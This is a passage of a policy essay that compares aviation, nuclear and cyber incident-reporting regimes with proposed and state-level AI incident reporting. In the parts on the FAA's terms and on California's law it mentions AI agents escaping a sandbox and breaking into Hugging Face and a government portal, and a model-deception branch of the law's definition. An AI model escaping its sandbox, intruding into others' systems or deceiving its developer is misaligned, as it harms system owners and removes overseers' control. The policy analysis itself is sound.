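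Broad categories would help to hide a developer's identity, and Pustozerova and colleagues would also keep narrative text out of standardised reports. But without narratives, the reports would lose much of what makes ASRS useful. Reynard values ASRS reports above all because they explain why something happened, and pilots give those explanations in their own words. With so few developers, some categories might also stay nearly empty for years.

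One option is to protect the individual reporter and accept that readers may recognise the company. Individuals file ASRS reports, and a large AI developer has enough staff that an engineer could remain anonymous. The messages between agents that an OpenAI team noticed in late May are the kind of thing people report to ASRS, and an outside custodian might have recognised their importance sooner. But if only five people had seen the messages, their managers could probably work out who reported them. An engineer also has more to fear from an employer than from a regulator, so a promise like the FAA's would not be enough. NASA's railroad system may be a better model, because railroads sign its agreements themselves and NASA lists employment action among the penalties reporters are protected from.

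A second reply is to collect reports from more kinds of organisation. Bommasani and colleagues want reports from users and downstream companies as well as developers. Many businesses deploy AI agents, so a custodian could disguise one such business much more easily than it could disguise OpenAI. The report might still reveal whose model the business used. It would also rarely explain what happened during training, which only the developer knows.

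A custodian could also give up on anonymity and rely on rules about who may read reports and how they may be used. It could know who filed a report, warn the other developers and publish very little. This would still improve on the existing voluntary databases, which, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out, usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. The FAA's waiver shows that protection can work without anonymity, because a pilot needs it only after the FAA has identified him. This approach does less to protect a company's reputation, because a regulator's promise not to impose a fine doesn't prevent bad publicity. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observed that the company that shares an incident suffers harms such as bad publicity, while everyone who learns from the incident benefits.

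Accascina would keep the individual reports confidential and make the lessons public by default, with narrow and time-limited exceptions. The company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but would not have the final say on whether publication is safe. This seems right for lessons that apply to several companies. But publishing a lesson about a technique only one company uses would reveal that company's identity, so the custodian would have to choose between warning the public and protecting the company's anonymity.

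### Would the FAA's terms suit a company?

The waiver's conditions were written for individuals, and a company would have trouble meeting them. Many pilots can go five years without the FAA finding a violation, but a company with thousands of employees and several products might not. The violation must also be inadvertent, which would exclude many management decisions. In the invented case from the first section, the manager postponed the repair deliberately, even if he did not expect anyone to steal passwords.

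The exclusion of crimes could be a bigger problem. When an AI agent enters someone else's computer system without permission, someone may have committed a crime. A custodian that copied NASA's rules might then have to send the report to prosecutors with the company's name on it. The protection could therefore have excluded some of the most serious incidents of 2026 and covered mainly near misses. ASRS works roughly this way, but a developer's lawyers would want to know whether an incident is protected before they let anyone report it.

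In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores argues that lawmakers may not want to offer immunity anyway, citing the escapes by AI agents that companies disclosed in the summer. He adds that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without waiting for a report, but the public knew nothing about several of these escapes until the companies chose to disclose them. Accascina replies that SAFE would at least provide a common record, which is true but does not answer the objection.

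The FAA's offer of immunity is attractive partly because a pilot who doesn't report may get caught. A developer whose agent misbehaves inside the company's own network can often expect nobody outside to notice, so immunity gives the developer little reason to report. A legal duty like Europe's would add some pressure, but the authorities would still need a way to find out when a company hadn't reported.

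## Nuclear operating reports held by an industry institute

American nuclear plants are much less able to hide an incident than AI developers are. Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, monitor the plants. Operators must also report shutdowns and other listed events to the NRC, and anyone can read these reports. The industry's franker documents go to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private non-profit body that utilities founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission had concluded that meeting the regulator's requirements was not enough and urged the industry to set and police its own higher standards.

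Every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, and the members control it. Each year they elect a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents from member utilities, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

### What INPO collects and who sees it

In INPO's Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network, analysts collect accounts of events at plants, pick out those that could happen elsewhere, and send members reports on them. When the NRC reviewed the system in the early 1980s, US plants alone were producing several thousand event reports a year, and screening them would have been expensive for any single utility. The analysts also ask plant employees for candid comments, and INPO justifies secrecy largely by pointing to those comments.

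INPO also evaluates the plants. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that INPO visited each plant about every 17 months and judged it against criteria broader and more demanding than the NRC's minimum requirements. INPO also rates the plants and shares the ratings with utilities' chief executives but not with the public.

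Unlike the FAA, which promised never to ask NASA for pilots' reports, the NRC reads INPO's evaluations but promises not to act on them. Under the procedures that GAO described, the NRC's resident inspectors had to read each evaluation and make sure that the utility had reported every significant safety issue in it. They could not keep a copy or base regulatory action on the evaluation. The regulator would therefore still learn of a serious fault, but from the utility's own report.

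| Document | Who holds it | Who may read it | Limit on the NRC | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory event report | NRC | Anyone | None | Yes |
| INPO report on a significant event | INPO, with copies at the NRC | Members, some other nuclear companies, NRC | No release without INPO's consent | No |
| INPO evaluation of a plant | INPO and the utility | The utility, NRC resident inspectors | No copies, no regulatory action based on it | No |

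INPO has no legal authority over its members and relies heavily on peer pressure. A chief executive whose plant does badly has to face colleagues who run other plants and may suffer for his mistakes. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) explains that INPO's founders expected that a single accident would ruin every nuclear company.

Utilities also face financial pressure to follow INPO. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, the other operators must contribute. In *Why is INPO far more effective*, the blogger Devanney argues that this made the plants insure each other, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho also reports that insurers consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to insure a reactor and what to charge. A utility that ignores INPO must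 still deal with the NRC, which can fine it or revoke its licence.

### Eight years in court

In 1984, the Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for its copies of INPO's event reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information. In a letter withholding reports of this kind, the NRC said that INPO supplied them voluntarily and in confidence, and that releasing them would make such information harder to get in future. The dispute ended with the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992).

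At the time, courts used a test from a 1974 case about companies that ran concessions in national parks. Commercial information counted as confidential only if its release would probably either make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The NRC relied on the first condition, but it could order the plants to hand over the reports, so it was hard to argue that it would lose them.

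A district judge sided with the NRC in 1986 because he thought reports sent voluntarily would be more candid, accurate and timely than reports sent under compulsion. An appeals panel reversed his decision and asked for more evidence. He ruled for the NRC again, and in 1991 a second panel also sent the case back. The judges on that panel wanted testimony from working-level employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO's analysts.

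That testimony would have been valuable well beyond this case, because there is little evidence on whether people report more candidly when their reports are kept secret. But INPO and the NRC never had to provide it, because the full court granted their request to rehear the case and threw out the panel's ruling.

The full D.C. Circuit then ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. The majority kept the 1974 test for information that a company must provide and adopted an easier one for information that it volunteers. Volunteered commercial information would be confidential if the supplier did not customarily release that kind of information to the public.

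The majority reasoned that if the government discloses reports, companies required to submit them will keep doing so, though the reports may become less reliable, while companies that submit them voluntarily may stop. The judges called this common sense, and it probably is, but the argument was weaker here because the NRC had the power to compel the same reports.

The Critical Mass group warned that agencies and companies could exploit the new rule. An agency could agree not to demand information if the company volunteered it, and the public would lose access to it. The group alleged that the NRC had already done something similar when it planned much wider mandatory reporting, then dropped the plan once INPO agreed to run a voluntary system. The majority answered that the Act doesn't require an agency to use its powers in whatever way makes the most information public. The practice is still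 worrying, even though the majority may well have read the statute correctly.

Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, wrote the dissent. She objected that a company could now make a category of information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, without any judge checking whether disclosure would do harm. She also thought INPO's reports, read alongside the NRC's responses, would show the public how well the NRC was doing its job.

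### The Supreme Court drops the harm test

Courts applied the 1974 test to compulsory reports until the Supreme Court rejected it in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps every year. A trial judge found that releasing the figures could do the shops some competitive harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release them. A grocers' trade association took up the appeal.

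The Supreme Court voted six to three to reject the requirement to show substantial competitive harm, because it appears nowhere in the statute. The majority gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. Information therefore qualifies if its owner keeps it private and submits it under an assurance of privacy, but the majority left open whether the assurance is necessary. The majority also saw no persuasive reason for the word's meaning to differ so much depending on whether the supplier had a choice about submitting the information, so the D.C. Circuit's distinction lost most of its importance.

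Justice Stephen Breyer agreed that the old test went too far, but he would have required genuine harm to the owner's business. He feared that without this requirement, the public would lose information because of officials' "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia". Ginsburg, by then on the Supreme Court, joined him. In her 1992 dissent, she had quoted a similar warning he gave as an appeals judge in 1983.

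A 2016 amendment may restore part of the harm requirement. Under it, an agency withholding a document under an exemption must generally be able to foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. It did not apply to the newspaper's older request, and the Supreme Court did not decide what the amendment requires for commercial information.

### An AI developer's report at a federal agency

Suppose that the developer in the invented case of the stolen passwords sends its full report to a federal agency, and a journalist asks for it. Official guidance, in the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, tells agencies how to apply the new test. The agency would work through roughly these questions:

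1. **Is the information commercial?** INPO's accounts of safety events counted as commercial, so an AI developer could make a good argument that its own incident reports do too. That might include the story of the postponed repair, even though the company's main reason for hiding it is embarrassment.
2. **Does the developer keep it private?** The agency can look at the developer's own practice or at the industry's. Anything the developer has already described in a blog post would fail, but the rest of the report could still qualify.
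3. **What did the agency lead the developer to expect?** A promise of confidentiality can be explicit, or the agency's past treatment of similar reports can imply one. If the agency announced in advance that it would publish such reports, the developer loses the protection by submitting one.

The agency may not have said whether it would keep the reports confidential. Crowell & Moring's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* notes that several courts since 2019 have not required companies to prove that they received an assurance of confidentiality. Even so, a careful developer would get one in writing. It could also submit a sworn statement explaining why the public should not see its reports, as INPO does under a later agreement with the NRC.

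Sharing a report with a few other companies probably wouldn't end the protection. INPO sent its reports to the entire nuclear industry, but the courts still treated them as confidential. The Department of Justice also relies on an earlier Supreme Court case in which the justices accepted that people can speak in confidence while expecting a limited group to hear them.

The developer would still depend on the agency's goodwill. In the food-stamp case, the newspaper argued that winning would not help the grocers, because the department could release the figures anyway. The Supreme Court relied on the government's statement that it would not release them. An AI developer might trust such a statement less if a new administration could change the policy.

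Lawmakers no longer have to choose between compelling reports and protecting the business secrets in them. Between 1992 and 2019, at least in the D.C. Circuit, voluntary reports had stronger protection than mandatory ones, which gave both companies and agencies a reason to prefer voluntary schemes. Now mandatory reports can get much the same protection. Agencies also have more power over what the public learns, because what they can later withhold depends partly on the promises they make when they collect reports.

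### Has INPO made plants safer?

INPO's greatest strength is that its inspectors know what to look for and can look almost anywhere. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's assessments are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Utilities presumably accept this because the results stay among colleagues. A utility that expected INPO's criticisms to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit would have good reason to show the inspectors less.

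The evidence that this improves performance is encouraging but limited. Camacho writes that the country has not had a nuclear accident since INPO's creation, and cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects. The researchers found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That gives utilities a commercial reason to cooperate, because even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million to recover from, according to INPO's Jeff Place.

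It's hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no similar American plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and plant operators gained experience. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place himself gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit.

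The accident record also leaves out some near misses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining. Both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant for years.

One objection to industry custody is that the people on INPO's board run the plants it criticises, and outsiders can't read the criticisms to judge whether they are too gentle. The NRC can read them, which provides a check, but it may come to rely on INPO. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut back one kind of special team inspection because INPO was carrying out similar evaluations. The NRC had also promised, in an early agreement, to consult INPO before seeking significant changes to the mandatory event reports.

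The clearest disadvantage to the public was that the NRC dropped some public safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices to plants a year, and GAO found that over two years it had dropped about 12 others for this reason. In one case, NRC staff were drafting a notice about relief valves with faulty settings at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. INPO sent out its own confidential report first, and the NRC dropped the notice. The public did not learn that the NRC thought the problem might affect other plants, although the plants still got the warning and much of the underlying information was available in the mandatory event reports. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had already reported the same problem.

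A similar worry has returned on a larger scale. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to reduce inspections at power plants, and that Nieh justifies this partly by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. Much of the evidence for that strength is in documents the public cannot read.

### Do AI developers share a common fate?

AI developers share some of the political risk. OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, and the government responded by planning a law for frontier AI companies in general. A much worse incident could lead governments to restrict the whole industry, as some did with nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

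The financial ties between AI developers are much weaker than those between nuclear utilities. No AI equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act makes Anthropic or Google pay for damage that OpenAI's agents cause. AI developers also compete for the same customers, so one might win business from a rival's accident. The utilities that founded INPO mostly served separate territories and gained almost nothing from a neighbour's accident.

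Even in the nuclear industry, new companies have been slow to join INPO. Camacho looked at nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors and found only one in INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hopes to join as early as this year. INPO says it has agreements or early contacts with a dozen more companies in the wider market, so more may join as their plants are built. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, thinks startups question any expense that does not directly help their profits and have not yet seen the benefits that older utilities have. A voluntary AI body could also struggle to recruit young companies, including those with the least experience of safety work.

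One of the reactor startups, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework before it understood how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. AI developers in the United States have no federal regulator that licenses their models and keeps inspectors on their premises. Without one, an industry exchange such as the Frontier Model Forum, or the proposed SAFE, could still collect frank accounts and circulate warnings, but it would have less leverage over a company that refused to take part.

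Without a comparable regulator for AI, secrecy would also hide more from the public. When INPO keeps its analysis of a reactor shutdown confidential, the public can still read the plant's mandatory report of the shutdown. If an AI industry body kept its members' reports confidential today, the public might never learn of many of the incidents. A legislature could reduce this problem by first requiring a short public notice of each serious incident, with the company's name and the basic facts, and leaving the detailed analysis to the industry body.

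## Cyber incident reports held by a US government agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), collects information about attacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Nuclear utilities have some say over what happens to the secrets they share with INPO because they elect its board, but companies have no such say over CISA. Congress has tried to win their trust by limiting what officials may do with the information. A 2002 law protects what companies volunteer, and a 2022 law, which has its own protections, will require many of them to report attacks.

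### Information that companies volunteer

The White House first proposed a public-records exemption for information about weaknesses in infrastructure. A House committee then widened it and added some protections that industry wanted, as the Congressional Research Service (2003) recounts. The result is the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which CISA runs. Under the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2024), a submission has to meet these conditions:

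- It concerns the security of critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on the country.
- It is not customarily public, and someone signs a statement certifying this.
- The company sends it to the programme's office, or to an official acting for the office, with a label saying that it expects protection.
- DHS has not used its legal powers to demand it.

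An AI developer could probably qualify by reporting a flaw that endangers a power company's software, but it would have more trouble qualifying with a report about an agent that misbehaved only during training.

Protection starts as soon as the office receives the submission. If the office later decides that the information doesn't qualify, the company can ask CISA to return or destroy it, so submitting the information carries little risk for the company.

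The last condition depends on whether DHS has used its powers, not on whether it could have. This leaves room for the kind of deal that worried the Critical Mass group in the INPO case. One safeguard in the law is that a voluntary submission never counts as compliance with another duty to report.

CISA may share information from the reports with federal employees who need it to protect infrastructure, and with contractors whose staff sign non-disclosure agreements. State and local governments can also receive it, but they must normally promise to use every available legal defence against public-records requests. Congress, its auditors at the GAO, DHS's inspector general and criminal investigators also have access. CISA can base public warnings on the information if it hides the source.

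Regulators may not use the information for unrelated regulatory purposes unless both the company and CISA's programme manager agree in writing. Nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. Anyone who obtains the same facts independently may still use them. But the regulation also keeps the company's own copies of a protected submission out of civil cases, so a company might try to shield an embarrassing document by sending it to CISA.

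Under the statute (U.S. Code, 2024), a federal official who knowingly discloses protected information without authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses their job. This provision does not cover contractors or state employees, but CISA can bar them from receiving such information again.

A company therefore relies much less on an agency's goodwill than the grocers did in the food-stamp case. But the protection has no end date, so the public may have to wait indefinitely. The office can lift it only if the company asks or if the information was already customarily public when the company sent it. A description of a weakness could stay secret long after everyone has fixed it.

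### The duty to report attacks

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The U.S. Code also requires an incident report to include what the company knows about, among other things, the affected systems, the weaknesses the attacker exploited, and the defences in place at the time. The company must send updates until it has resolved the incident.

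The organisation that suffers the incident has the duty to report it. If this duty had been in force in July 2026 and had covered both companies, Hugging Face would probably have had to report the break-in by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI would have had to report at most the intrusion into its own network. Lawmakers who want reports from the developer of a misbehaving agent need a different rule.

The act's protections appear in the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*. Reports are exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws, and a company doesn't lose a trade secret by including it. Federal agencies may use the information only for five purposes:

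1. cybersecurity
2. identifying threats and weaknesses
3. dealing with a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm
4. dealing with serious threats to children
5. preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes that arise from the incident, and certain other listed crimes

The fifth purpose covers crimes by a company's own staff as well as by outsiders, so a company would want advice before writing its report if its employees may have broken the law.

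Governments may not use information they obtained solely through a company's report to CISA to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. They may still use reports when writing general cybersecurity rules. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill before Congress, would set similar limits.

Under the act, nobody can demand the report in discovery or use it as evidence, and the same applies to any record that the company created solely to prepare it. Other records remain available. In the invented case of the stolen passwords, a plaintiff could still obtain the engineer's warning and the manager's reply, because both existed before anyone considered reporting to CISA. This is a better rule than the one in the 2002 programme, because reporting doesn't leave the company worse off and the company can't use its report to hide older evidence.

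| | Volunteered information (2002 law) | Incident reports (2022 law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | CISA | CISA, with other agencies also receiving the information |
| Who may read it? | Approved federal staff, contractors, and state and local governments; Congress | Federal agencies, for the five purposes |
| Can a regulator use it against the company? | Only with written consent | No, with exceptions |
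| Can a plaintiff use it? | Only with the company's consent | Not the report, but older records remain available |
| What can the public see? | Warnings that hide the source | Warnings that hide the victim |

CISA must make each report available to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours, and agencies that receive cyber incident reports directly must pass them to CISA within 24 hours. Rapid sharing helps when several sectors use the same vulnerable software, but it also means a company has to trust many more people than the staff of one agency. The act's section on protecting reports sets no prison term for officials who leak them, though other laws may.

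The limits on regulators' use of these reports could protect companies less as the government tries to reduce duplicate paperwork. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the new rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). If a regulator expressly accepts CISA reports as satisfying its own reporting rules, the act lets that regulator use them in enforcement. If a company instead reports only to its regulator, which then forwards the report to CISA, the regulator already has the information.

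### Four years without a final rule

Companies don't yet have to send these reports, because the duty takes effect only when CISA issues a final rule. Congress gave CISA two years to publish a proposal and another 18 months to finalize it. CISA published the proposal in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), CISA then set a target of May 2026 and planned another round of public meetings for the spring. A lapse in DHS's funding delayed the meetings until June, when more than 1,200 people took part.

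CISA missed its next target, in September, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect early in 2027.

The funding lapse explains only a few months of the delay. A bigger problem was that Congress left CISA to settle who must report and what counts as a reportable incident. The act mentions events such as a "substantial" loss of a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, but does not define "substantial". CISA had to set a threshold that would work for dams, banks and hospitals. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) estimates that CISA's proposal would have covered about 316,000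 organisations in 16 sectors.

Many companies thought this far too broad. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists their objections, including too many reports about minor incidents, overlap with other rules, and the amount of sensitive information that victims would have to hand over. Companies have an interest in reporting less, but they are right that a low threshold would fill CISA's files with details of their defences after attacks that did little damage. The drawback of a high threshold is that CISA would miss small attacks that only look important when an analyst sees several together.

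In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) warns of the same problem with the term "critical safety incident" in OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law. A legislature can avoid the wait by defining the term in the statute, as California did, but it then has to pass another law if it gets the threshold wrong.

### The 2024 intrusion

The protections described so far restrain officials, regulators and plaintiffs, but they do nothing to stop a hacker. From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder had access to part of CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool. CISA had used this system to collect information from facilities with dangerous chemicals, under a programme meant to protect them from terrorists. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the system stored:

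- surveys of which chemicals a facility had, how much, and how it stored them
- assessments of the facility's weaknesses
- security plans, with details such as locks, alarms and computer defences
- personal details of people whom CISA checked for links to terrorism before they could enter restricted areas

The intruder exploited newly discovered flaws in a remote-access product from the software company Ivanti and installed a program for running commands on the device. On 19 January, CISA had ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same product. CISA's director later wrote that the agency had complied quickly on its own systems, but evidently the precautions came too late or did not work. Someone also used the flaws to compromise a second system, CISA Gateway.

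CISA's public notice says that investigators found no sign that the intruder got beyond the Ivanti device or took any data. But in a notice to Congress, DHS said that the system was "antiquated" and gave investigators so little visibility that CISA could not confidently rule out access or theft. Senator Charles Grassley enclosed that notice and the director's reply with a letter asking CISA for more answers (Grassley, 2025). The personal records covered 506,191 people. Most held little beyond a name, date of birth and gender, but some included passport numbers.

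DHS also told Congress that much of the information about facilities might be available from public sources. This is plausible for a chemical plant's address, but less so for an assessment of the plant's weaknesses.

CISA took the system offline and isolated it from the rest of the agency's network. It advised users to change any password they had also used elsewhere, and offered 18 months of identity protection to people it had vetted. These were sensible emergency measures, but CISA's notice describes no lasting change to what the agency stores or for how long. In March 2025, Grassley was still asking whether CISA had finished its investigation.

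Journalists reported the intrusion in March 2024, and DHS notified Congress on 29 March, but CISA (2024) did not write to the facilities until 20 June, nearly five months after discovering the break-in. Companies, by contrast, will have 72 hours to report incidents to CISA, although notifying the government is easier than working out which facilities and individuals to warn. A custodian of confidential reports should still have its own deadline for telling the people who submitted them that someone may have read them.

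### The risk of keeping everything in one place

Collecting reports centrally helps analysts connect incidents that seem unrelated, which would be much harder if each sector kept its reports to itself. CISA's voluntary reporting form, released in November 2026, describes attackers' methods in standard terms for this purpose.

The same collection would be very useful to an attacker because it would show which organisations had been vulnerable, how intruders got in, and what defences they faced. A collection of AI incident reports would be much smaller because there are few frontier developers, but a single report could describe how to bypass the safeguards of a model that millions of people use.

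The 2022 act requires CISA to protect reports at least to the federal "moderate impact" standard, the middle of three levels, which is meant for systems whose breach would cause serious but not severe or catastrophic harm. That standard may suit most individual reports but be too low for a large collection of reports on unrepaired weaknesses. Someone independent should probably test the system too. CISA did its own assessment of the chemical system before authorising its use.

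A custodian can also reduce the damage from a break-in by collecting less. The 2022 act requires CISA to write procedures for anonymising, safeguarding or deleting personal information that has no direct connection to a cyber threat. An AI custodian could take a summary of an incident and leave the full transcripts, which contain customers' data, with the developer. But investigators would then depend on what the developer chose to show them, as METR did on its first visits to OpenAI. Collecting less can also make it harder to notify people affected by a break-in. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people it vetted, so it had to ask the chemical facilities to notify them.

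The custodian could keep companies' names in one system, technical descriptions in another, and the key that links them somewhere else, so that one break-in would not expose everything. This would delay analysts who need to reach a company in an emergency, though probably not by much. The chemical system held all four kinds of information together, but CISA had controls between the system's parts, which may have limited what the intruder could reach.

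Encryption makes stolen files unreadable unless the thief also gets the keys. CISA had encrypted the personal data but later found copies of the keys in the same system, though it said the intruder could not have seen them. A custodian should keep the keys elsewhere, so that nobody has to rely on such an assurance. Even then, encryption gives little protection against someone who takes over the account of an employee who is allowed to read the files.

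A deadline for deleting records might have helped most in this case. Dark Reading's *Threat Actor May Have Accessed Sensitive Info on CISA Chemical App* (2024) notes that the chemical security programme expired in July 2023. Six months later, CISA still had personal records going back to December 2015. It may have kept them in the hope that Congress would revive the programme. If a rule had required deletion within, say, three months of the expiry, the intruder would have found far less.

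Deleting incident reports is harder because investigators may need them later as evidence. The company could keep that evidence instead. CISA's proposed rule would make companies preserve records of an incident for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). The custodian could then delete the most dangerous technical details from its copy once everyone had repaired the flaw. Other agencies would also have to delete their copies, which under the 2022 act they may have had since the day after the report arrived.

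## State offices as holders of AI incident reports: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have put a duty to report on the companies that develop frontier models, whereas CISA's rule will put it on organisations that suffer a cyber attack. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and companies report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Under New York's RAISE Act, reports will go to a new office inside the state's financial regulator. Under Illinois's SB 315, they will go to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general. Arnold and Llerena note that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so the states differ mainly in how quickly companies must report and what happens to the reports afterwards.

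### What developers must send to California

An earlier version of SB 53 would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, who enforces the law. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators replaced the attorney general with the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) before passing the bill. They also dropped a requirement to hire independent auditors from 2030. Like NASA, which collects aviation safety reports, Cal OES holds the reports but doesn't seek penalties. California did not copy the other protections in NASA's system.

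The law's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours. But that notice goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, so Cal OES may not be the first to hear about the most dangerous incidents. Its own form has to ask for only four things:

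- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model

The developer may amend the report if it learns more. The section does not require the developer to explain the cause, hand over logs or say what it has repaired. This limits the harm a leak could do, since a short description is unlikely to include working instructions for an attack. It also means Cal OES would learn far less from a report than METR's investigators learned at OpenAI.

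Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, which is linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page in the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's section of the site. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, must also report when no incident has occurred. They must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They could be more useful than the incident reports, because developers often use their most capable models internally before anyone outside can. The weakness of this duty is that it covers only the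 assessments developers make. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess less if its duty to report depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum for that assessment.

According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a risk counts as "catastrophic" under the law only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

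### Who may read California's reports

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act. So are employees' reports to the authorities under the law's whistleblower provisions.

Cal OES must restrict anything about internal use to staff with a specific need to know it, but the section has no equivalent rule for incidents involving a model that the public already uses. Cal OES or the attorney general may also send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. They can still send the report even if they find such risks, and they don't have to warn the developer or hear its objections.

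California also can't control what a federal agency does with its copy of a report. A journalist could request that copy from the agency under the Freedom of Information Act, and the developer would probably have to rely on Exemption 4, as INPO did.

The list of documents that officials may pass on does not include the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because these summaries are among the most likely sources of information that matters for national security, which is mostly a federal responsibility. A developer may disagree, since the summaries describe models its rivals have never seen.

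The reporting section does not limit how reports may be used. According to O'Melveny, the attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the law. The section does not stop the attorney general from using a report as evidence, or keep the report out of a private lawsuit. Even a two-paragraph statement has to explain why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, and that explanation concedes a good deal to a plaintiff. The developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to read the definition narrowly and file nothing.

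Employees are one check on companies that fail to report incidents. LawAI explains that employees are protected from retaliation if they tell the authorities about such a failure. The protection does not cover contractors, who often do safety testing, and the labour commissioner can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two companies publicly known to have trained a model above the threshold, OpenAI and xAI. Others have probably joined them since, but even with the name removed, a single incident could be traced to one of a few companies. If the first report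 covers no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether any occurred and went unreported.

### The Hugging Face breach did not qualify

On 10 August 2026, a California legislative committee held a hearing on the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the committee that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Cal OES later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

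This is clearly right for three of the four branches of the definition. The branches on model weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury, and nobody died or was injured. The damage was also far too small to meet the third branch, which covers catastrophic harm.

The fourth branch, on models that deceive their developer, is harder to apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That seems too broad, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and the exclusion is for tests meant to elicit deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this part of the definition, and that the main obstacle is the required increase in catastrophic risk.

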